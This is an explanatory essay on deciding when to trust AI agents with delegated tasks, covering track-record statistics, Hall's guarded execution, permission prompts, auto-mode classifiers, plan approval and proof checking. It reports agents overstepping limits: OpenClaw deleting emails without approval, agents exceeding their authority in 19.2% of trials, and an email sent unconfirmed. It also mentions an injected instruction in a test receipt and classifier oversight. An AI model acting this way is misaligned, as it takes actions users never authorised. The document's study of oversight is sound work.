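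Fifty runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, or about one in seventeen. A single failure in 50 runs raises that limit to 9.1%. For infrequent tasks, a record may never become long enough to be useful. An assistant that pays one bill a month would need 250 years to complete 3,000 clean runs.

The limit is easy to misuse because it is the highest failure rate consistent with the record, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who adopt such limits to be cautious may get bad results when they base further decisions on them. Suppose that delegating a booking saves five minutes and a failed booking wastes two hours. At a failure rate of 5.8%, the user would lose an average of about seven minutes per booking to failures, and should not delegate. But if the user initially considers every failure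 rate equally likely, the probability that the next run fails after *n* clean ones is 1/(*n* + 2). After 50 clean runs, this probability is 1.9% and the average loss is 2.3 minutes, so delegating is worthwhile.

There is more than one way to represent having no prior information, and the choice can change whether the user should delegate. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives a 1.0% probability of failure instead of 1.9%. If a failure would lose the user six hours, they should delegate at 1.0% but not at 1.9%. The paper therefore recommends using whatever information is available, which for an assistant might include how the same model performs similar tasks for other people.

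### When the record does not apply

These calculations assume that the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the runs are independent, the assistant's behaviour has not changed, and the user notices every failure. Any of these assumptions can easily be false.

Suppose an assistant has made 200 train bookings within one country without a mistake, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.5%. The user now asks it to book a first trip abroad, which involves a border crossing, another currency and a ticket that must carry the name in the user's passport. The assistant has never made a foreign booking, so its record sets no limit on how often it might fail at them.

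Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Any case belongs to many classes, such as bookings, foreign bookings and bookings made on a Tuesday, and the failure rate may differ between them. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. However, narrowing the class also reduces the evidence. If 40 of the 200 journeys involved a change of trains, the limit on the failure rate for those journeys is 7.2%. If six involved a sleeper, the limit for those is 39%. Statistics alone can't settle which class to use, so the user has to know enough about travel to recognise that crossing a border probably affects the failure rate and booking on a Tuesday probably doesn't.

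An agent's track record sometimes fails to carry over because the new situation differs in a way the user would not think of. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The same task and instructions had worked for weeks on a test inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that her real inbox was much larger, and that the agent appears to have lost the instruction to wait when it compressed the mail to fit its working memory. It began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

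The second assumption fails when many runs repeat the same case. An assistant that has accepted the same weekly meeting 50 times has shown very little about how it handles invitations. If 60 bookings were spread across five websites, and success depended only on whether the assistant could use the site, the record would count as about five independent runs. The limit would then be 45% instead of 4.9%.

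The third is a statistical version of Hall's second objection. Strictly, the count restarts at zero after each update to the model. The old record still has some value, since the new version may well resemble the old one, but the formula gives no way to calculate how much. The user can make better use of the old cases by running them again on the new version, which software engineers call *regression testing*. If the user has kept 60 varied cases with known right answers, and can run them without booking anything, an evening of testing may replace a year spent building a new record.

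An assistant can also change without an update, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did after a high rating for an unreasonable refund.

The fourth assumption is often the weakest. If users notice only a fraction *f* of failures, a clean record gives an upper limit only on the rate of failures they notice. Dividing that limit by *f* gives the limit for all failures. Suppose an assistant archives 300 messages and the user doesn't complain about any of them. If the user would have noticed only one in five wrongly archived messages, the upper limit on the error rate is 5% rather than 1%. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on supervising coding agents, 13 of 21 experienced users said subtle bugs that pass review were among their main concerns.

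Users may also mistake their own agreement for the assistant's success. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the agent favoured an option the researchers had picked at random. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time, and because it was random, its merits can't explain their agreement. Maes's agents stored the actions a user approved as examples for the future. If such an agent influenced its user as strongly as Claude Code did, it could grow more confident from approvals it had itself brought about.

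### Choosing cases instead of waiting for them

Rare faults can take a long time to show up in ordinary use. A fault that appears in one ordinary case in 500 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in the first 100. A user who suspects where the fault is can test for it directly and may find it in a single run.

A simulation lets the user create such cases without risking real money or messages. Hall mentions watching an assistant in simulation as one form of Maes's approach. But a simulation contains only what its maker thought to include, so it may leave out the circumstances that cause trouble, as Yue's test inbox did.

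*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to choose what to show users of a robot or self-driving car. In most situations, the machine's choice of action hardly matters. A car on an empty motorway can drift slightly without harm, but in traffic it has to respond at once if the car in front brakes hard. The paper calls a situation *critical* if the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome.

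Their definition uses a quantity Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward that the machine has learned to expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. A situation is critical when

max Q(*s*, *a*) − average Q(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where the maximum and average are over all possible actions, and *t* is a threshold. As an invented example, five steering choices on an empty road might have the values 10, 10, 9, 10 and 9. The best is only 0.4 above the average. With a stopped lorry ahead, the values might be 10 for one choice and −40 for each of the others, and the gap would be 40.

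The method selects the situations that the machine treats as critical and shows what the machine would do in them. A user can then see whether the machine would take the wrong action, whether it treats harmless situations as critical, and whether the selection omits an obvious danger, such as a red light.

The first of two user studies tested how 72 people respond to each kind of fault, using the paddle game Pong. Some participants saw a set of critical situations that was either correct or contained one fault, and others learned only that the program won 95% of its games. Seeing a wrong action clearly reduced trust. Missing situations did not significantly reduce trust ratings, perhaps because people have to notice that something is absent.

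In the second study, 60 people judged two programs that steered a simulated car. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed about once every 640 time steps, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants saw ten critical situations for each program, ten random ones, or a one-minute recording. They then said how likely they would be to take over the steering in various situations. Only those who had seen critical situations said they would be significantly more likely to take over from the worse program than from the better one.

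The two programs crashed at almost the same rate, so their track records alone would have given people little reason to treat them differently, but seeing ten well-chosen situations did. However, participants' trust ratings favoured the better program by a margin that was not statistically significant. Those who had seen critical situations were also less likely to take over from either program, so the display increased their trust in the worse one too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is demanding, because users need to know the task well enough to spot what is wrong or missing.

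*You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) addressed a problem closer to mail sorting, where only the user knows whether a program has filed a message correctly, and has time to check only a few. The study compared ways for the program to select those few, such as picking the messages it classified with the least confidence or those least like its training examples. These methods helped people find failures without working through long lists of correct results. Some also found messages that the program had filed wrongly with high confidence, which users would miss if they checked only the doubtful cases.

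The formula for clean runs doesn't apply to hand-picked tests. Fifty difficult cases are not a random sample of everyday work, so passing all of them doesn't show that the everyday failure rate is at most 5.8%. Random cases are better for estimating that rate, though hand-picked ones are better for finding where an assistant fails.

### Tests for language-model assistants

Huang and colleagues' method needs a score for every action the machine could take. Users of a language-model assistant have no such scores, because the assistant can write any message and use many tools. They can still sort its actions by how bad a mistake would be.

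Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified each action, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample over-represents long tasks such as programming, so the figure for a personal assistant may be quite different. At the same rate, a user who watched 1,000 actions would see about eight that couldn't be undone. That is too few to judge how well the assistant handles such actions, so the user should test them separately.

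For skills, the closest modern equivalent of these methods is a test suite, a collection of tasks with a way to check each result. Li and colleagues' benchmark is a large test suite, and a user can build a small one. For a skill that files expense claims, the tasks might include an ordinary receipt, one in a foreign currency, a duplicate, a dinner with one client and one friend, and a receipt containing an instruction for AI systems to approve it. If the assistant works on copies, a failure does no harm. A short program can check the amount and the account, but the user has to decide the right answer for the dinner.

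The assistant should also attempt each task without the skill. Otherwise the user can't tell whether the skill makes the results worse, as even curated skills sometimes did in Li and colleagues' tests.

One run per task isn't enough, because a model may respond differently each time. An assistant that handles a foreign receipt correctly 80% of the time will usually pass a single test, but it will pass five in a row only about 33% of the time. If the author revises the skill after each failure, the final version may pass only because the author has fitted it to those tasks. It helps to keep a few tasks aside until the end.

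SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran AI agents through thousands of trials in 2026, and that the agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of the trials. This figure is an average over the researchers' own scenarios, so a particular assistant may fail more or less often in a user's home. But it is a good reason to test whether an assistant stops where it has been told to, as well as whether it finishes the job.

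### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's study of autonomy also found that more experienced Claude Code users let it run without approving individual actions more often, but interrupted it more often too. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

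Anthropic interprets this to mean that users stop approving each action and instead watch for when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* views the same figures less favourably, judging that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, they left about nine in ten turns uninterrupted.

Some of the increase may have nothing to do with trust. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed a setting, so some people may have just been adjusting the product to their taste. People who disliked the assistant and gave it up early also never reached 750 sessions. Anthropic has since announced a different default for several subscription plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so a new user may now let the assistant work alone without having decided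 to.

These figures measure reliance but don't show whether it was justified. Interruptions are also a poor measure of mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort interruptions by reason, about a third were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% were because the user had changed the requirements. A rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% could mean that Claude made more mistakes, that users got better at catching them, or that they gave it harder work.

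One result comes closer to measuring correctness. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This pattern is consistent with users having good reason to intervene less. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and software is easier to check than most work because people can run it. Anthropic cautions that the change may be slower or take another form in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

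*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their own earlier behaviour, which avoids the problem of users who drop out. It studied 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

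Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving and inspected the code less. They consider the fall in comments evidence of less careful inspection, but better code would also give a careful reviewer less to comment on. They had no measure of the code's quality, and all four of the agents they compared received updates during the period, so the data can't show whether reviewers became careless or correctly noticed an improvement.

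Other evidence makes some loss of attention plausible. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of software practitioners said their attention to what agents do was limited or had declined. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI also weakens the skills people need to supervise it.

If users check an assistant's work less carefully over time, its record can appear to improve when the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose it gets four cases in 100 wrong throughout the year. A user who notices three of the four in January and only one in December will see the apparent failure rate fall from 3% to 1%, and may check even less carefully as a result.

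The user can guard against this by randomly sampling the assistant's past actions, including ones that seemed fine at the time, and checking each one thoroughly. If 30 randomly chosen archived messages all belong in the archive, the limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. A run of 300 messages without a complaint would seem to support a stronger claim, but that claim depends on the user having noticed mistakes as they happened.

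## Approving actions case by case until a trusted set has grown

A user who samples an assistant's past actions finds mistakes after they have happened. To prevent them, the user can have the assistant ask before it acts. But an assistant that asks about everything saves little work, so it needs a way to learn when it can stop asking. Maes's agents used a confidence threshold for this. Hall's method uses a set of rules that the user has read and approved.

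### Guarded execution

Hall treats a behaviour as a machine that is always in some *state*, meaning the current values of a set of variables. When an event arrives from outside, the behaviour computes new values for the variables, and some of these control what the assistant says or does. Under *guarded execution*, the assistant handles each event in four steps:

1. It computes the new values but holds them in a queue, without acting on them.
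2. It compares the situation and the proposed action with its *trust library*, the collection of rules the user has approved.
3. If the library covers the action, the assistant carries it out.
4. If not, the assistant records the situation for later and runs a *contingency behaviour* that the user chose in advance.

Hall describes two contingency behaviours. An available user can choose the *okay query*, which displays the state before the event, the event and the proposed next state, and asks whether the action is okay. The display includes variables with no visible effect, such as the subgoal the assistant is working on. A user who is away can choose a *safe abort*. During a phone call, for example, the assistant might say "Cancel transaction" and hang up. Users have to trust the contingency behaviour too, so Hall expects a few standard ones to become common.

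Each entry in the trust library has the form

(*s*, *e*, *v*, *x*),

which means that if the state fits the description *s* and the event fits the pattern *e*, then the variable *v* should take the value *x*. The library covers an action only if it has a matching entry for every variable in the new state. One variable without an entry is enough to trigger the contingency behaviour.

This partly answers Hall's worry that an assistant may change after the user has come to trust it. If the behaviour changes and computes a different value for some variable, the old entry no longer matches, and the assistant must ask the user again.

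### Buying a concert ticket by phone

Hall's example is a program called BUYTIX, which telephones a ticket agency, speaks in a synthetic voice and takes answers from the telephone's keys. It first tries to buy grand tier seats for up to $100 each. If that fails, it tries orchestra seats for up to $50. (The printed program gives the orchestra limit as $100, but Hall's description and his sample rule both use $50.)

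On the first call, the user wants one ticket. The trust library is empty, so the assistant has to ask about every step.

| The agency's answer | What the assistant proposes to do next | User |
|---|---|---|
| A grand tier ticket is available | Ask its price | Approves |
| It costs $120 | Ask about orchestra tickets instead | Approves |
| An orchestra ticket is available | Ask its price | Approves |
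| It costs $40 | Order it and ask for the total | Approves |
| The total is $43 | Ask for a confirmation number | Approves |
| The agency gives the number | Authorise payment of $43 and hang up | Approves |

All six steps are sensible, and a $3 service charge is nothing unusual.

Some time after the call, the user starts a second stage called *trust growth*. The assistant goes through the situations it recorded and turns each one into general rules, using a technique called *sound scenario generalisation*. In the example, each rule keeps the conditions that the program's action depended on and drops the other details. When the agency quoted $40, the program only checked whether the price was above its $50 limit. The resulting rule is therefore that if the assistant is checking the price of an orchestra ticket and receives a number no greater than 50, it should order the tickets. The assistant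 then asks the user whether this rule is desirable.

Hall's *Systematic incremental validation of reactive systems via sound scenario generalization* (1995) describes a technique that automatically states and proves general rules about what a program does. A rule is "sound" if it correctly describes the program's behavior in every case it covers. The proof concerns only the program, so the user still has to decide whether the rule is a good one.

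The six steps produce 26 rules, because each rule covers one variable and a step can involve several. The user accepts the first 18. Under the 19th, an assistant placing an order would go on to ask for a confirmation number after receiving any number as the total price, even if the agency had asked for $4,300. The user rejects this rule and two others that also lack a limit, and confirms 20 in total. The remaining 3 are redundant because other rules cover them.

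To repair the program, the user adds a line that stops the purchase if

total charge > 1.1 × number of tickets × price per ticket.

On the first call the limit would have been $44, so the purchase for $43 would still have gone through.

The old library may not suit the repaired program, but the user doesn't have to start again. In a step called *trust reuse*, the assistant generalises the recorded situations again, using the repaired program, and compares the results with the rules the user has already approved. It copies any approved rule that comes out the same, in this case all 20. The three situations behind the rejected rules now produce rules that respect the limit, and the user confirms them.

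On the next call, the user wants two tickets, and the agency offers grand tier seats at $95 each. The assistant needs approval for only one of the four steps, the one after the $95 quote, because it has never heard an acceptable grand tier price before. It pays the $200 total without asking, which is more than four times the amount the user approved on the first call but below the $209 that the new limit allows.

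As the library grows, the assistant asks less often. The user can request a *non-coverage report*, which lists situations the library doesn't yet cover. In Hall's sample report, approved rules cover what to say after every answer except two: an orchestra price above $50 and a shortage of orchestra seats. The report also shows that no agency has yet hung up mid-call. The user can create these cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Hall suggests simulating the early rounds when a behaviour will run only once or has to work the first time.

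A track record can't provide such a list. From fifty calls without a failure, a user could estimate an upper limit on how often the assistant fails, but couldn't tell that nobody had ever hung up on it.

### Why reading the rule exposed the fault

The user was right to approve the $43 total, and would have been right to approve $41 or $42. The missing limit matters only when an agency adds an outrageous charge, and a user who approved every step might make hundreds of calls before that happened. The general rule made the problem visible after a single call in which nothing had gone wrong.

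The inconsistency in the printed program illustrates the same point. A user could learn whether the assistant's limit was $50 or $100 by reading the rule, but not by approving the purchase of a $40 ticket, since both limits would allow it.

With this method, the computer verifies each rule by proving that it matches the program, and the user does the validation. Hall objected to Weld and Etzioni's planner because users can't write a complete specification in advance. His own method doesn't require them to, because the assistant drafts the specification piece by piece from situations that have come up, and the user accepts or rejects each piece.

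### What the method needs

Hall made up the calls and the user's answers and reports no study with real users, so it is uncertain whether people would reject the 19th rule. It comes after 18 acceptable ones, and its only fault is a missing limit. The Pong experiment by Huang and colleagues suggested that such omissions are hard to notice.

Approving a bad rule also does more harm than approving a bad action. A user who approves one excessive charge loses money once, but approving the 19th rule lets the assistant pay any charge on every later call without asking.

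The number of rules has to be manageable. BUYTIX is a short program, but a single call produced about four rules for each step. At that rate, a task with 60 different steps would produce about 260 rules, and few people would read all of them carefully.

The program's variables must also include everything that matters to the user. Suppose the user can't go out on Thursdays, but BUYTIX has no variable for the date of the concert. No rule will include the date, so the user gets no chance to object. The non-coverage report will not include it either, because the report lists only combinations of things the program represents. An empty report therefore does not mean that the user has considered everything relevant.

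The hardest requirement for today's assistants to meet is that the behaviour must consist of explicit rules. BUYTIX compares the price with a number in a line of code, which another program can find and turn into a condition. A language model may also reject a ticket as too expensive, but it contains no such line of code. If asked, it can write out a rule, such as accepting service charges of up to 10%. The user can judge whether that is a good rule, but has no proof that the model will follow it.

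Guarded execution still works with a language model, because the surrounding software can hold back an action, check it against a list and enforce a spending limit without knowing how the model chose the action. But the user has to think of the limit, and the user in Hall's example had not. For a routine task, a model could instead write an ordinary program like BUYTIX, and the user could apply Hall's whole method to that program.

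### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Many of today's assistants use something like the okay query but have no equivalent of trust growth. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts (Anthropic later put the figure at 97%) and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

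A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only two commands in every 100 deserve a refusal, a perfectly attentive user will approve 98%. A better test is to give people something they ought to refuse. For Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action. The published figures give the following totals:

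| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

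The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts less. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session resembles what Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers, who approved more and commented less as they gained experience.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one allowing any command that starts the programming language Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so this rule permits almost anything. It has the same fault as Hall's 19th rule, but nobody showed the user what it covered and asked whether they wanted that. The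 user may have been thinking only of a harmless script that kept triggering the prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic responded by letting the classifier make most of these decisions, in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March. It became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps too. In Claude Code, reading files and editing those inside the current project normally need no check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not Claude's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want a persuasive but wrong justification to influence the decision. When the classifier blocks an action,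 Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends any very broad rules that users have written.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's test of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work, an early version missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Some users had made a vague request to tidy something up, and others had approved a similar action once before. The classifier generalised from that one approval without the user's confirmation. Hall's method prevents this second kind of mistake by showing the user the general rule before relying on it. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

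Results from ordinary use also favour auto mode, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

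A classifier like this is meant to stop actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own systems. It has much less basis for deciding whether the user would pay $120 for a concert ticket. When the assistant asks the user to okay an action, the user can object because it is risky or because they don't want it. A personal assistant that stops asking needs another way to learn what its user wants.

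### Approving a plan first

An assistant can interrupt less by asking the user to approve a whole plan before it starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, so they seem to read plans more critically. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show whether they notice mistakes.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. Each participant worked through six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action, such as setting an alarm for a given time.

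He and colleagues varied whether people could intervene in planning and in execution, which produced four groups. Participants involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each action before it happened and could accept it, comment on it or specify a different one. Where users were not involved, the assistant's plan or actions went ahead automatically.

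The table gives the percentage of participants in each group whose task ended with the correct result:

| Task | Neither stage | Execution only | Planning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Alarms | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Involvement helped when there was something the user could fix. The currency task required two transactions, but the assistant's plan put both into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless the user changed the plan. Some participants split the step and completed the task, though most of those who had the chance did not. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could see and change its actions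 were more likely to correct this.

The original plan for the alarms was already correct, and participants who could edit it made it worse on average. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Intervening also took more mental effort and left people less confident about the stage they had taken part in.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%. The results for individual tasks suggest that most people trusted whatever plan they saw, rather than guessing. Between 75% and 97% of answers were calibrated on the three tasks with good initial plans, depending on the task and the group, compared with only 3% to 27% on the three with flawed plans. Someone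 who trusted all six original plans would score exactly 50%.

Editing the plans did not make people better at judging them. He and colleagues think this is probably because the flawed plans were plausible. The plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

Even when the plan was fully correct, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases, or about a third. In nearly all of these, the assistant either got a detail wrong, such as a date or amount, or failed to produce a usable action. Approving a plan therefore doesn't ensure that the model will turn it into the right actions.

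Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes. Participants were also working for small bonuses on tasks that the researchers had chosen, so they didn't know what they wanted as well as real users do. The flaw in the currency plan was somewhat artificial, since it came from a rule of one action per step that participants had only just learned in a tutorial. But the other two flawed plans did not depend on that rule, and participants were just as bad at judging them.

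### Actions that people want to approve

People don't want to approve every action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, for five ordinary tasks. OpenClaw found a payment deadline in a folder of documents, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and identified the right version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

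The students trusted the agent least with the email, rating their trust at 3.10 on average, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. One student admitted having told it to send the email but still thought it should have let a person review the text first.

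Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. The user may be satisfied with the work but regret that the agent did something they would not have authorised. Eight students had the same reaction in the scheduling task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. Like Baier's babysitter, the agent had gone beyond its job, which is a mistake even if the result is good.

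The students' wish for approval was lowest, at 2.40, for the assignment task, even though submitting the wrong file could have cost them a grade, so a task's importance did not explain their reactions. The agent only identified the file, and they could check its answer before doing anything. The email had already gone to someone else, and they couldn't take it back. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people object most when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't establish which difference mattered.

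The evidence has other limits. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and their version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview, so the result is partly a reaction to one product's design. The email also received the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the loss of trust may have come from its quality. But the students knew that the email went to a test account, and they might have objected more strongly if a real professor had received it.

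Even users who want to decide on important actions themselves can approve dangerous ones without reading them if most of the requests they see are routine. An obvious remedy is to ask only about actions that can't be undone, which were rare in Anthropic's earlier study of what agents do.

Asking for approval less often may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Each request must also make a mistake easy to recognise. Most people can read a draft email and tell whether they want to send it, but far fewer can judge a line of computer commands that way.

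### Verification levels for skills

An assistant could also decide how often to ask according to how thoroughly someone has checked the skill it is using. Metere proposes a system of this kind. He works for Enclawed, a company that develops software for running agents securely, and the proposal draws on its product. Each skill would carry a list of the kinds of action it needs, such as deleting files or making payments, and one of four verification levels:

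| Level | What someone has done | When the assistant asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing beyond making the skill available | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | An approved reviewer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its list | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to do damage | As for declared skills, with further checks during the session |
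| Formal | A program has produced a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for tested skills |

Metere describes the last level as aspirational. Actions the software can undo need no approval at any level, because it keeps a copy of the earlier state.

The argument for the system is that people who are asked about every irreversible action end up approving everything, so each prompt removed makes them more likely to pay attention to the rest. An assistant can't raise a skill's level during a session, and if it changes the skill's text, someone has to verify the new version before the next session. Otherwise, an assistant could load a tested skill, rewrite it, and keep the original's permissions.

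A skill passes the tests only if every change it makes matches an entry in the software's log of approved actions, and vice versa. This check catches a file deleted without permission, for example. But it compares only the type of action and its target. If the user has allowed the assistant to add a line to a particular file and it adds the wrong line, the change still matches the log.

Metere reports that in 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison detected every fault he had planted and raised no false alarms. He did not try the system with users, so there is no evidence yet that they would read the remaining prompts more carefully.

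Metere's system also gives the user less say than Hall's method does. Hall's user approves rules about when to buy a ticket and how much to pay. In Metere's system, someone other than the user confirms that a skill makes only the kinds of payment on its list, and the assistant then makes those payments without asking. A skill for buying tickets could reach the tested level and still choose seats that cost more than its user wanted to spend.

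## Machine-checked proof

At Metere's highest verification level, a skill would come with a proof that it stays within its list of actions. A user who can check the proof doesn't need to know whether the skill's author was careless or malicious. The user has to trust only the statement being proved and the program that checks the proof.

Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. A checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. That takes no insight, so the checker can be a fairly small program that many people have examined, and it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

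### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied this idea to programs from untrusted sources. George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a computer, the *host*, to be able to run a stranger's program safely at full speed. A digital signature can show who made a program, but as Necula points out, even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. In his scheme, the supplier sends a proof along with the program:

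1. The host publishes a *safety policy*. It lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions each one requires, and what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
2. The supplier works out the program's *verification condition*, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The supplier then proves the formula and attaches the proof.
3. The host works out the verification condition again from the program it received, and checks that the attached proof establishes that formula.
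4. If the check succeeds, the host can run the program as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

As a made-up example, suppose the policy allows a program to read only memory cells 0 to 99, and the program reads cell 2*i* for every whole number *i* from 0 to 49. The verification condition is

if 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 49, then 0 ≤ 2*i* ≤ 99.

The proof takes one step, since doubling the first inequality gives 0 ≤ 2*i* ≤ 98. If an attacker intercepts the program and makes it read cell 3*i* instead, the host works out a new condition, 0 ≤ 3*i* ≤ 99, which is false when *i* is 49, so no proof of it can pass. If the attacker instead changes 2*i* to *i* + 10 and attaches a matching proof, the check succeeds, but the altered program is also safe because it reads only cells 10 to 59.

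The host is safe only in the sense its policy defines. In Necula's main example, the supplier writes low-level code that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the code to read only valid memory and to return a whole number. Code that always returned zero would meet this policy. The policy is enough for a host that wants to protect its memory, but a user who delegated the sum also wants the right total.

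### AI proofs checked in Lean

Mathematics in 2026 provides the clearest examples of people accepting an AI's result without knowing how the model found it. Many of these results are proofs written in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical statements and proofs. A proof counts as valid only if a small program called the *kernel* accepts it.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof by working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long, so someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

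The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
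- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy that malicious code in the original files could not affect.

Computers could do nearly all the work for the last three. The first required people who understood both the hypothesis and Lean well enough to tell whether the Lean version expressed the hypothesis.

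A valid proof establishes a theorem however the model came up with it, so mathematicians can accept the Riemann hypothesis without a complete human explanation of why it is true. They also want that explanation, which Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted was still missing.

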